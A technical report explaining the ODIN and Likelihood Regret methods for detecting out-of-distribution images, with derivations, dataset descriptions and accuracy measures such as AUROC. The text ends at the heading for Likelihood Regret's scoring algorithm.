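# ODIN and Likelihood Regret for out-of-distribution detection: how they work, how accurate they are and what they cost

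## The detection problem, the input sets and the measures

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a neural network comes from a different source than the network's training data. Inputs from the same source are called in-distribution. The usual concern is that a deployed classifier, such as one that sorts medical scans, will label an image unlike any in its training set. If it assigns the label with high confidence, users have little reason to check it.

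This report covers two methods for detecting such inputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, presented in 2018 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. ODIN slightly changes the image, then softens and reads the output of a trained classifier. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020), presented that year at NeurIPS, another such conference, introduced a score for a different kind of network. The score measures how much better a model of the training images could account for one image if part of the model were adjusted to fit that image.

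### Why a classifier labels everything

A classifier with N classes produces N raw numbers for an input x, one per class. These are the logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_N(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(f_k(x))}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x))}$$

The softmax outputs are positive and add up to 1, so all the probability goes to the known classes and none is left for "none of these". Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and horses gives an image the logits 5, 2 and 1. The softmax probability of "cat" is then 0.94. If the logits are −5, −8 and −9, it is still 0.94, because only the differences between logits matter. An image that matches every class badly can therefore get the same confident label as one that matches "cat" well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes softmax values as relative scores among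 the known classes. They need not measure whether the input belongs to any of those classes.

The exponential worsens the problem because it grows quickly. Doubling the first set of logits to 10, 4 and 2 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.94 to 0.997. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence they found to this fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

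Training does not penalize a classifier for confidently labeling inputs unlike those it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The network has learned whatever features separate cats from dogs. If the airplane has one of those features, the network labels it with confidence, even though an airplane looks nothing like either animal.

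*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that some of this overconfidence comes from the architecture. ReLU units pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If an input is multiplied by an ever larger number α, it eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a fixed rate as α grows. For almost any starting input, one logit's rate is higher than all the others', so the gaps between it and the rest grow without limit and the largest softmax probability tends to 1. Dividing all logits by a constant, which is one of ODIN's two steps, does not change this limit.

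Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but a similar effect occurs in practice. Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, classified it with 99.9% confidence. They then forced the pixel values back into the allowed range, and the confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the resulting images. The effect was milder on images that were not altered this way. The classifier's average confidence was 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 0.800 on house numbers and 0.825 on blurred noise.

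### A score and a threshold

Those averages are far too high for house numbers and noise, but they are lower than the average for familiar photographs, and a detector can use this difference. It computes a score for each input, accepts the input as in-distribution if the score is above a threshold δ, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Raising δ catches more OOD inputs but also causes more false alarms on familiar ones.

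Hendrycks and Gimpel used the simplest score available, the largest of the softmax probabilities:

$$s(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

This is the softmax score, and their method is called the maximum-softmax baseline. It needs no new training and no second model. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showed how to build tests for it from existing image collections. *VOLTA* (2026), a paper on calibrating networks, still calls it the most widely used baseline. ODIN builds directly on it, and *SABRE* (2026), a paper on choosing among detectors on a budget, describes ODIN as a sharpened form of the same score.

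Li and colleagues grant that the baseline remains hard to beat on the standard tests, but they object to what it measures. A low softmax score means that the classifier's output is spread over several known labels, which can happen with an ordinary image. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show objects from more than one class. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were markedly less certain about these photographs than about the rest of the collection, and scores computed from the logits separated them only poorly from OOD images. Pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, got scores much like those of familiar photographs. ODIN starts from the same logits, so the objection applies to it too. How much accuracy ODIN loses as a result depends on the images and can only be determined by testing.

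### Models that need no labels

Likelihood Regret belongs to another line of work, which uses generative models and does not use classes. A generative model assigns each image x a probability density p(x), called the image's likelihood, and training adjusts the model to give the training images high likelihoods. The variational auto-encoder (VAE) is one such model. Its encoder maps an image to a distribution over short codes, and its decoder maps codes back to images. Together they provide a computable lower bound on the log likelihood.

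Likelihood can fail badly as a score for detecting OOD images, even though images of a foreign kind ought to be improbable under the model. A model can rate house numbers as more probable than the photographs it was trained on, which led Xiao and colleagues to look for a different score. Li and colleagues add a theoretical reason why likelihood is not enough. The probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio between its density under the foreign source and its density under the familiar one, and a model of the training images gives only the second density.

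The basic difference between the two methods is that ODIN needs a classifier, and hence labelled training images, while Likelihood Regret needs a VAE, which learns from images alone. Likelihood Regret therefore also works where no labels exist. Anyone who already runs a classifier can add ODIN without retraining it, but would have to train a VAE as an extra model to use Likelihood Regret.

### The input sets

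Both papers take one public image collection as in-distribution, train on part of it, and test whether the detector can separate the held-out part from a different collection. Nearly all the images are 32 by 32 pixels, some of them after shrinking or cropping.

The most important collection is CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It has 60,000 colour images in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but in 100 classes of 600 each, including beavers and lawn-mowers. Both collections have 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

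Netzer, Wang and colleagues built SVHN (Street View House Numbers) from more than 600,000 digits in Google's street photographs, and describe it in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, describes a version with 32-by-32 images centred on a single character. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Fashion-MNIST uses the same format for pictures of clothing and shoes.

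The LSUN dataset has about a million labelled images for each of 10 kinds of scene and 20 kinds of object (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015, *LSUN*). Liang and colleagues used the 10,000 scene images in its test set. iSUN holds 8,925 photographs of natural scenes, which Xu, Ehinger and colleagues (2015), in *TurkerGaze*, selected to show to people online while tracking their eyes by webcam. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, with 10,000 test images from 200 classes. CelebA contains more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities' faces, according to DagsHub, a data-hosting site.

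The way researchers reduce large photographs to 32 by 32 pixels matters. Liang and colleagues made two versions each of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet. The "resize" version shrinks the whole picture and keeps its composition. The "crop" version cuts out a random patch, often little more than texture. By their statistical measure of distance, the crops tend to lie further from CIFAR-100 than the resized pictures. Tiny ImageNet is also drawn from ImageNet, which includes classes similar to those of CIFAR-10. Hein and colleagues removed these classes from their own ImageNet test set. If they are left in, some images that count as OOD may show a familiar kind of object.

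The remaining input sets are artificial. In uniform noise, every colour value of every pixel is drawn independently, with all values equally likely. For Gaussian noise, Liang and colleagues drew the values from a bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1 and clipped them to the range from 0 to 1. About 62% of the values fall outside that range and become 0 or 1, which gives these images more contrast than uniform noise. A constant image is filled with one random colour.

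| Input set | Role in the ODIN paper's main tests | Role in the Likelihood Regret paper's main tests |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | In-distribution | In-distribution and OOD |
| CIFAR-100 | In-distribution | None |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | In-distribution and OOD |
| MNIST | None | OOD |
| SVHN | None | OOD |
| CelebA | None | OOD |
| LSUN | OOD (crop and resize) | OOD (resize) |
| Tiny ImageNet | OOD (crop and resize) | None |
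| iSUN | OOD | None |
| Uniform noise | OOD | OOD |
| Gaussian noise | OOD | None |
| Constant images | None | OOD |

When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the two papers' main tests share only two out-of-distribution sets, LSUN and uniform noise. ODIN's main tests do not include images of house numbers (SVHN), the classic hard case for generative models.

### AUROC and the false positive rate

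A detector's accuracy depends on its threshold, so researchers report measures that either cover all thresholds or use one chosen by a rule. To illustrate both kinds, suppose a detector gives five familiar images the scores 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.70, and five unfamiliar images the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. A higher score means "more familiar".

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. With five images of each kind, it is the fraction of the 25 possible pairs in which the familiar image scores higher.

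| Familiar image's score | Unfamiliar images that score lower |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.97 | 5 |
| 0.93 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 3 |
| Total | 21 of 25 |

The AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. A value near 0 means the detector ranks almost every pair in the wrong order.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare ODIN, whose scores are probabilities, with Likelihood Regret, whose scores are differences between log likelihoods. It also means that a badly overconfident classifier can still make a decent detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was 91% confident about noise but still reached an AUROC of 0.90 on it, because its confidence in real digits was usually higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also point out that AUROC stays the same if you treat the unfamiliar images as the positives and reverse the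 sign of the score, so it doesn't matter that Likelihood Regret gives high values to unfamiliar images.

The other common measure is the false positive rate (FPR) at a threshold chosen to give a set true positive rate (TPR). Liang and colleagues count in-distribution images as positives, so the TPR is the share of familiar images that the detector accepts, and the FPR is the share of unfamiliar images that it accepts. In the example, an 80% TPR requires four of the five familiar images to pass, which happens when the threshold is just below 0.90. One unfamiliar image, at 0.95, also passes, so the FPR is 20%. A 95% TPR requires all five familiar images to pass, since four would give only 80%. The threshold drops to just below 0.70, and the unfamiliar images at 0.95 and 0.80 also pass, so the FPR is 40%.

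The error rate has doubled, although the detector and the images are the same in both cases. This matters because Liang and colleagues report FPR at 95% TPR, while Xiao and colleagues report it at 80%. Lowering the threshold to reach a higher TPR can only raise the FPR or leave it unchanged, so reporting at 80% can make a detector look better than reporting at 95%. Converting one figure into the other requires the full set of scores.

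Another obstacle is that Xiao and colleagues do not say which images count as positive, a choice that affects the FPR at 95% TPR but not AUROC. If the unfamiliar images in the example are the positives, the detector has to flag all five of them to reach 95% TPR. It must then flag every image that scores 0.95 or less, including three of the five familiar ones, so the FPR is 60% instead of 40%. The FPR columns of the two papers therefore cannot be compared, and any comparison of accuracy has to use AUROC.

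A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in use. Hein and colleagues tested the maximum-softmax baseline with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, and measured an AUROC of 0.850. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate that "good" on a scale they call debatable. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the same detector also accepted 78.3% of the SVHN house numbers.

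## Derivation: how ODIN scores an input

ODIN changes the maximum-softmax baseline score in two ways. It divides all logits by a large temperature T before the softmax, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score.

### The algorithm

ODIN has three settings: the temperature T, the step size ε and the threshold δ. It scores an image x as follows.

1. Run the network on x and record the class ŷ with the largest logit.
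2. Divide every logit by T and apply the softmax. The probability of class i is now
$$S_i(x;T) = \frac{\exp(f_i(x)/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(f_j(x)/T)}$$
3. Compute the gradient of log S for class ŷ with respect to the pixels. This gives one number per pixel value, which measures how fast the log score changes with that value. Networks compute gradients by back-propagation, the procedure also used in training.
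4. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the score:
$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$
5. Run the network on the perturbed image and take its largest softmax probability at temperature T.
6. Accept x as in-distribution if this score is above δ, and flag it as OOD otherwise.

With T = 1 and ε = 0, ODIN's score is the same as the baseline's. ODIN uses the perturbed image only for detection. The label of an accepted image still comes from the original x, so ODIN never changes the classifier's predictions.

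Typical settings are T = 1000 and ε = 0.0014. Liang and colleagues chose them, using sample OOD images, for six of the seven OOD sets they tested on a CIFAR-10 DenseNet, a common image-classification architecture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.0014 is about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, far too small for a person to notice. Some implementations take an even smaller step. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026), which compares eleven detection scores, applies the same ε after normalization, which subtracts the average pixel value and divides by the standard deviation. The division stretches the scale, so the same ε is a smaller change in brightness.

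### Why the temperature can change the order of two images

Dividing all logits by the same positive number never changes which class has the highest logit, but it can change which of two images gets the higher score. Suppose a classifier has the classes dog, cat, car and truck. It gives a familiar photograph of a dog the logits (10, 8, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar image the logits (6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5).

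| T | Score of the familiar image | Score of the unfamiliar image | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.917 | Wrong |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.657 | Right |
| 10 | 0.391 | 0.321 | Right |
| 100 | 0.26386 | 0.25662 | Right |
| 1000 | 0.25138 | 0.25066 | Right |

To see why, write Δᵢ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class i. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(f_ŷ/T) gives

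$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{i \neq \hat y} \exp(-\Delta_i/T)}, \qquad \Delta_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_i(x)$$

The dog photograph has gaps of 2, 10 and 10. At T = 1, the cat class adds exp(−2) = 0.135 to the denominator, while car and truck together add less than 0.0001. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the closest competing class, and the large gaps to car and truck barely raise it. The unfamiliar image has three gaps of 3.5, which together add only 0.091, so it scores higher than the dog photograph.

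At T = 1000 the exponentials are all close to 1, and exp(−Δ/T) is almost exactly 1 − Δ/T, so each gap affects the score in proportion to its size. The dog's gaps add up to 22 and the other image's to 10.5, so the dog gets the higher score. A much lower temperature would be enough for this pair, since the order already flips at a T of about 1.4.

### The large-T expansion

Liang and colleagues make the argument general by expanding the exponential one term further, as 1 − Δ/T + Δ²/(2T²). They define two averages over the N − 1 classes other than the predicted one:

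$$U_1(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i, \qquad U_2(x) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i^2$$

U₁ is the mean gap between the top logit and the rest, and U₂ is the mean squared gap. Putting the expansion into the softmax formula gives

$$S_{\hat y}(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{N - \dfrac{N-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \dfrac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

The score increases with U₁ − U₂/(2T), so both rank images in the same order. A larger mean gap (U₁) raises the score, and a larger mean squared gap (U₂) lowers it.

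U₂, the mean squared gap, equals U₁² plus the variance of the gaps, so if two images have the same U₁, the one with the larger U₂ has more uneven gaps. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have the more uneven gaps. They suggest that this is because some classes share features and others do not. Their example is a CIFAR-10 dog, whose "dog" output lies close to "cat" but far from the vehicle classes. A patch cropped from a Tiny ImageNet picture also had one large output, but its other outputs lay close together. U₂ therefore lowers the scores of familiar images especially, and a large T nearly removes this effect by shrinking U₂/(2T). In the example above, U₁ is 7.33 for the dog and 3.5 for the other image, and U₂ is 68 and 12.25. At T = 1000, U₂/(2T) is only 0.034 for the dog and 0.006 for the other image.

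The expansion is accurate only if the gaps are small compared with T. At T = 2 it gives −9.7 for the dog and 0.4 for the unfamiliar image, which is the wrong order, even though the true scores are already in the right order. The expansion is reliable at high temperatures, but the exact formula, in which the closest competitor dominates, better explains the failure at T = 1.

The algebra is also the same for familiar and OOD images. If the image with logits (6, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) were the familiar one, T = 1 would give the right order and T = 1000 the wrong one. Raising T helps only if familiar images have larger mean gaps, and the evidence for that consists of measurements on particular networks. Liang and colleagues plotted U₁ for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found larger gaps for CIFAR-10 images than for the OOD sets. They also plotted the average U₂ at a given U₁ for the same DenseNet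 and for two versions of Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For noise images and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, however, their tuning selected T = 1.

In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a separate team (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in CLIP, a newer kind of network trained to match images with captions. With ImageNet as the familiar set, familiar images had higher top logits and lower remaining logits than OOD images. Their score, LogitGap, has the same formula as U₁ when it covers all classes. But they got better results by leaving out the classes with the lowest logits, because those logits overlapped heavily between familiar and OOD images. In their tests with 100 ImageNet classes, averaging over the top 20% to 50% of classes worked well. ODIN can't make this selection because a very large T gives all classes equal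 weight, including those that carry little information.

There are also unfamiliar images that a score is unlikely to catch, however it weighs the logits. Liang and colleagues trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and gave it images from the other 20. A red pepper, from one of the 20, produced outputs much like those of an apple, from one of the 80. In both cases the second and third largest outputs were close to the largest. Temperature only changes how the score weighs the logits, so it can do little to separate two images whose logits are nearly the same.

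### Proposition 1: the error levels off

The table above shows both scores approaching 0.25 as T grows. Even a high temperature does not erase the difference between the images, because the gap between their scores shrinks at a predictable rate and which score is higher eventually stops changing.

Liang and colleagues prove this as their Proposition 1. They measure the detection error at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. With equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, the error is the average of the share of familiar images that the detector rejects, which is 5%, and the share of OOD images that it accepts. The proposition states that, without input perturbation (ε = 0), this error tends to a constant c as T goes to infinity. The constant depends on U₁ and on the two sources of images.

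The proof rescales the score. By the exact formula, 1/S is 1 plus the sum of the exponentials, so

$$T\left(N - \frac{1}{S_{\hat y}(x;T)}\right) = \sum_{i \neq \hat y} T\left(1 - e^{-\Delta_i/T}\right) \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{i \neq \hat y} \Delta_i = (N-1)\,U_1(x)$$

The left side increases with S, so it ranks images in the same order as the score. At T = 1000, it is 21.90 for the dog, where the limit is 22, and 10.48 for the unfamiliar image, where the limit is 10.5. A threshold on the softmax score therefore becomes a threshold on U₁ as T grows. If that threshold is the value of U₁ that 95% of familiar images exceed, the share of OOD images that also exceed it is the limiting false positive rate, which determines c.

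The proposition explains why raising the temperature eventually stops improving accuracy. In the plots by Liang and colleagues, accuracy hardly changes once T is above 100. The proposition does not guarantee that c is lower than the error at T = 1. That depends on how U₁ is distributed over familiar and unfamiliar images, which can only be determined by testing.

Liang, Hou and colleagues state a theorem that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than the softmax score's whenever the temperature T exceeds 2(N − 1), where N is the number of classes. However, the theorem as stated does not require the two thresholds to accept the same share of familiar images, and without that condition a lower false positive rate need not mean a better detector. By Proposition 1, the two scores also become equivalent as T grows. The temperature requirement is also demanding, since a classifier with 1,000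 classes needs a temperature above 1,998, about twice what ODIN uses.

### How this differs from calibration

Researchers also use temperature scaling for calibration, which aims to make a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. When a well-calibrated classifier labels images with 90% confidence, about 90% of those labels are right. A modest temperature is usually enough for calibration. *STAMP* (2026), a paper on predicting how well models cope with new kinds of data, fitted T for a range of ImageNet models on 2,000 held-out images. The highest T among the models with a working classifier layer was 1.37.

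ODIN's temperature is several hundred times higher, which makes the scores useless as probabilities. With ten classes and T = 1000, an image whose top logit exceeds the average logit by 10 gets a score of about 0.101, barely above the 0.1 of a uniform guess. ODIN uses only the order of the scores, but the threshold also sits just above 1/N and has to be set to several decimal places.

### What the input perturbation adds

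Once the temperature is high, raising it further achieves nothing, so any additional accuracy has to come from the pixels. Let g be the gradient of log S for the predicted class at temperature T, with one entry gⱼ per pixel value. For a small change d to the image, the log score changes by about the sum of gⱼdⱼ. ODIN sets each dⱼ to ε times the sign of gⱼ, so every product becomes ε|gⱼ| and none is negative:

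$$\log S_{\hat y}(\tilde x;T) = \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon \sum_j |g_j| + o(\varepsilon) = \log S_{\hat y}(x;T) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 + o(\varepsilon)$$

The sum of absolute values is the L1 norm of the gradient, and o(ε) is an error that shrinks to zero faster than ε. To first order, no other change of at most ε per pixel value raises the log score more.

This reverses the standard method for making an adversarial example. An attacker shifts each pixel slightly to lower the softmax score of the true class until the network makes a mistake. Liang and colleagues adapted this idea to raise the score of the class the network already predicts, so they don't need to know the true class.

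Which logits the step changes depends on the temperature. Differentiating the log of the softmax gives

$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i} S_i(x;T)\,\big(\nabla f_{\hat y}(x) - \nabla f_i(x)\big)$$

Each class has a weight equal to its softmax probability. For the dog photograph at T = 1, "cat" has a weight of 0.119 and the two vehicle classes have weights near zero, so the step mainly raises the "dog" logit relative to the "cat" logit. At T = 1000, all four weights are about 0.25, so the step raises the top logit relative to the average of all four.

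An expansion by Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, shows the same thing from the side of the score. With f̄ for the mean of all N logits and V for their variance,

$$\log S_{\hat y}(x;T) = \frac{f_{\hat y}(x) - \bar f(x)}{T} - \log N - \frac{V(x)}{2T^2} + O(T^{-3})$$

The first term is U₁ in another form, since the top logit minus the mean of all logits equals (N − 1)/N times U₁. At T = 1000 the variance term is negligible. Combining this with the first-order gain, ODIN ranks images approximately by

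$$\big(f_{\hat y} - \bar f\big)(x) \;+\; \varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x (f_{\hat y} - \bar f)(x)\big\|_1$$

The temperature no longer appears in the formula. The score is now the gap between the top logit and the average logit, plus a term that is larger for images on which a small change to the pixels can widen that gap quickly. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), which introduced a detector based on gradients alone, describes ODIN's use of gradients as implicit, because the score still comes from the network's output. The gradient affects that output through the second term.

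Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image both have a gap of 5, and the gradient norm of the gap is 900 for the familiar image and 300 for the unfamiliar one. A perturbation with a step of 0.0014 adds a bonus of 1.26 to the familiar image's gap and 0.42 to the unfamiliar one's, which makes the familiar image's gap larger by 0.84.

### Do familiar images have larger gradients?

The perturbation helps if the gradient norm tends to be larger for familiar images, as in that made-up case. Nobody has proved that it must be, but Liang and colleagues observed it in plots. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, with T = 1000, the norm was larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most OOD images. They also compared images with equal softmax scores, on the DenseNet and two Wide ResNets, and the familiar images again tended to have the larger norm. The second comparison is more relevant because it shows that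 the gradient carries information that the score does not. However, it covers only three networks, all trained on the same ten classes.

*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the method, relies on the same observation. It uses the step size that raises the scores of familiar images the most, because a large rise should help distinguish them from unfamiliar ones.

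Chen, Yeh and colleagues have challenged the idea.

*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shifts the pixels to lower the softmax score instead of raising it as ODIN does, and reports that the scores of unfamiliar images fall further than those of familiar images. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this change cut the baseline's average false positive rate over six OOD sets from 37.2% to 31.4%, but raised its AUROC only from 0.898 to 0.901. The paper argues that ODIN's step tends to make the network falsely confident about OOD images that resemble the training classes, while adding little confidence for familiar images because it is already high.

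The two findings look incompatible. To first order, a step up and a step down change the log score by the same amount, so the images that gain most from ODIN's step should also lose most from the reverse step. Temperature may explain part of the conflict. At T = 1, the weights of all the competing classes sum to 1 minus the softmax score, so a familiar image with a score of 0.99 has a small gradient because its score is close to the maximum. At T = 1000, no score is near 1 and this effect disappears. Comparing images with equal scores, as Liang and colleagues did, also removes much of it. But Chen and colleagues also got good results from a version with temperature scaling, so temperature is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

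The pattern also depends on which gradient one measures. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) reports that gradients collected at each layer of the network were much larger for OOD images than for familiar ones. ODIN's explanation concerns only the gradient of the log score with respect to the pixels.

### Why a large step hurts

The first-order formula is exact only as the step size approaches zero. Szymkowiak and colleagues tested how accurate it is at ODIN's step size. They used four ImageNet classifiers, 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 OOD images, with T = 1000 and a step of 0.357 brightness levels. For each image, they measured how far it could move in ODIN's direction before the network's response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10%. The median distance was between 0.015 and 0.13 brightness levels, depending on the network and the image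 set. ODIN's step was longer than the measured distance for every image on two networks, and for at least 93% of images on the other two.

The score still moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images, but the median change was only 31% to 64% of what the gradient implied. This weakens the gradient-norm explanation, which depends on how much each image gains. If the familiar image in the made-up case above gained 31% of what was predicted and the unfamiliar one 64%, the gains would be 0.39 and 0.27, and the familiar image's lead would shrink from 0.84 to 0.12. Szymkowiak and colleagues did not test CIFAR-10 classifiers in this way, so the shortfall could be different for the networks in the original plots.

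In a ReLU network, the prediction fails when the step crosses from one linear region into another, where the gradient is different. A longer step crosses more boundaries, so the gradient at the starting point predicts the final score less well. Liang and colleagues found that detection got worse when ε was very large, and they think the likely cause is that the higher-order terms of the expansion are no longer negligible. If the formula held at every distance, the scores of familiar images would keep rising with ε. Because it doesn't, the scores peak, and Hsu and colleagues choose ε by searching a coarse grid of six values for that peak. They suggest halving the result in case it overshoots.

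## Derivation: how Likelihood Regret scores an input

Likelihood Regret measures how much the likelihood bound for an image improves after refitting the model to that image. It is meant to avoid the failure of plain likelihood.

### Where likelihood fails

Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that almost every major type of generative model, when trained on CIFAR-10, gives SVHN house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. Researchers usually state likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) reports averages of 3.46 for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for SVHN with Glow, a model that turns images into noise through reversible steps.

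Xiao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a VAE, Glow and PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. They trained all three on CIFAR-10 and measured the average bits per dimension:

| Model | Uniform noise | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Constant images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5.98 | 4.12 | 3.63 | 2.49 |
| Glow | 9.38 | 4.05 | 2.65 | 0.76 |
| PixelCNN | 10.17 | 3.57 | 2.39 | 0.85 |

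A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so the VAE's gap of 0.49 bits per value between CIFAR-10 and SVHN adds up to about 1,500 bits per image. The VAE therefore assigns a typical SVHN house number about 2¹⁵⁰⁰ times the probability of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. When its likelihood is used to detect SVHN images, the AUROC is 0.193, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The failure depends on the kind of image and on which dataset is used for training. All three models assign noise a lower likelihood than photographs, and the VAE's likelihood separates the two perfectly. Likelihood also reached an AUROC of 0.982 when Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10.

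The quality of the VAE's reconstructions doesn't help much either. Older detectors encoded and decoded an image, then treated a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image was out-of-distribution. But the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 also reconstructs house numbers well, and one trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) does the same with handwritten digits.

Havtorn and colleagues think that the models learn low-level features, such as edges, that are common to many kinds of images and dominate the likelihood. They trained one VAE with several layers of codes on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both the same images. Features in the early layers were strongly correlated between the two models, and features in later layers were less correlated. They also replaced the codes in the lower layers with codes that the model generated from the layers above. Reconstructions of out-of-distribution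 images then looked more like the training data, which suggests that the lower layers had supplied the details that differed from it. Other researchers have blamed background pixels, contrast or the complexity of the image. *Resultant* (2024), a paper on detection with generative models, reviews these explanations and describes the basic cause as unresolved.

### The VAE and its lower bounds

A VAE models an image as the result of two random steps. It first draws a code z from a fixed prior distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. It then draws the image x from $p_\theta(x|z)$, a distribution that the decoder, a network with weights θ, computes from z. Xiao and colleagues use codes of 100 numbers, and for each pixel value their decoder outputs a probability for each of the 256 brightness levels.

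The likelihood of an image averages over all the codes that could have produced it:

$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a 100-dimensional code and a neural decoder. Most codes contribute almost nothing to it, so the VAE uses a second network, the encoder, to find the ones that contribute most. The encoder, with weights φ, takes x and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code. These define a normal distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ that approximates the true posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, the distribution of codes given the image according to the prior and the decoder.

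The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can measure the size of the encoder's error. For two distributions q and p, KL(q‖p) is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is never negative and is zero only if the distributions are the same.

By the definition of conditional probability, $p_\theta(x) = p_\theta(x,z)/p_\theta(z|x)$ for every code z. Taking logs, adding and subtracting $\log q_\phi(z|x)$, and averaging over codes drawn from the encoder gives

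$$\log p_\theta(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\!\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x,z)}{q_\phi(z|x)}\right]}_{\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi)} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\big)$$

The term $\mathcal{L}$ is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It can't exceed the log likelihood because the KL term can't be negative, and it falls short by exactly the encoder's error. A VAE can compute the ELBO, unlike the log likelihood, and training adjusts both networks to raise its average over the training images. The ELBO is also equal to

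$$\mathcal{L}(x;\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image from its code, and the KL term penalizes codes that are unusual under the prior. *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) argues that the expectation mostly reflects pixel textures, while the KL term reflects what the image shows. Either term might reveal an out-of-distribution image, but the two can cancel out when combined into one likelihood.

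The importance-weighted bound comes closer to the log likelihood by drawing K codes from the encoder and averaging inside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L}_K(x;\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z^1,\dots,z^K \sim q_\phi}\!\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_\theta(x|z^k)\,p(z^k)}{q_\phi(z^k|x)}\right]$$

With K = 1, this bound is the ELBO. As K grows, it approaches the true log likelihood, even if the encoder is poor. Dividing by $q_\phi$ corrects for how often the encoder produces each code.

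### The score and the algorithm

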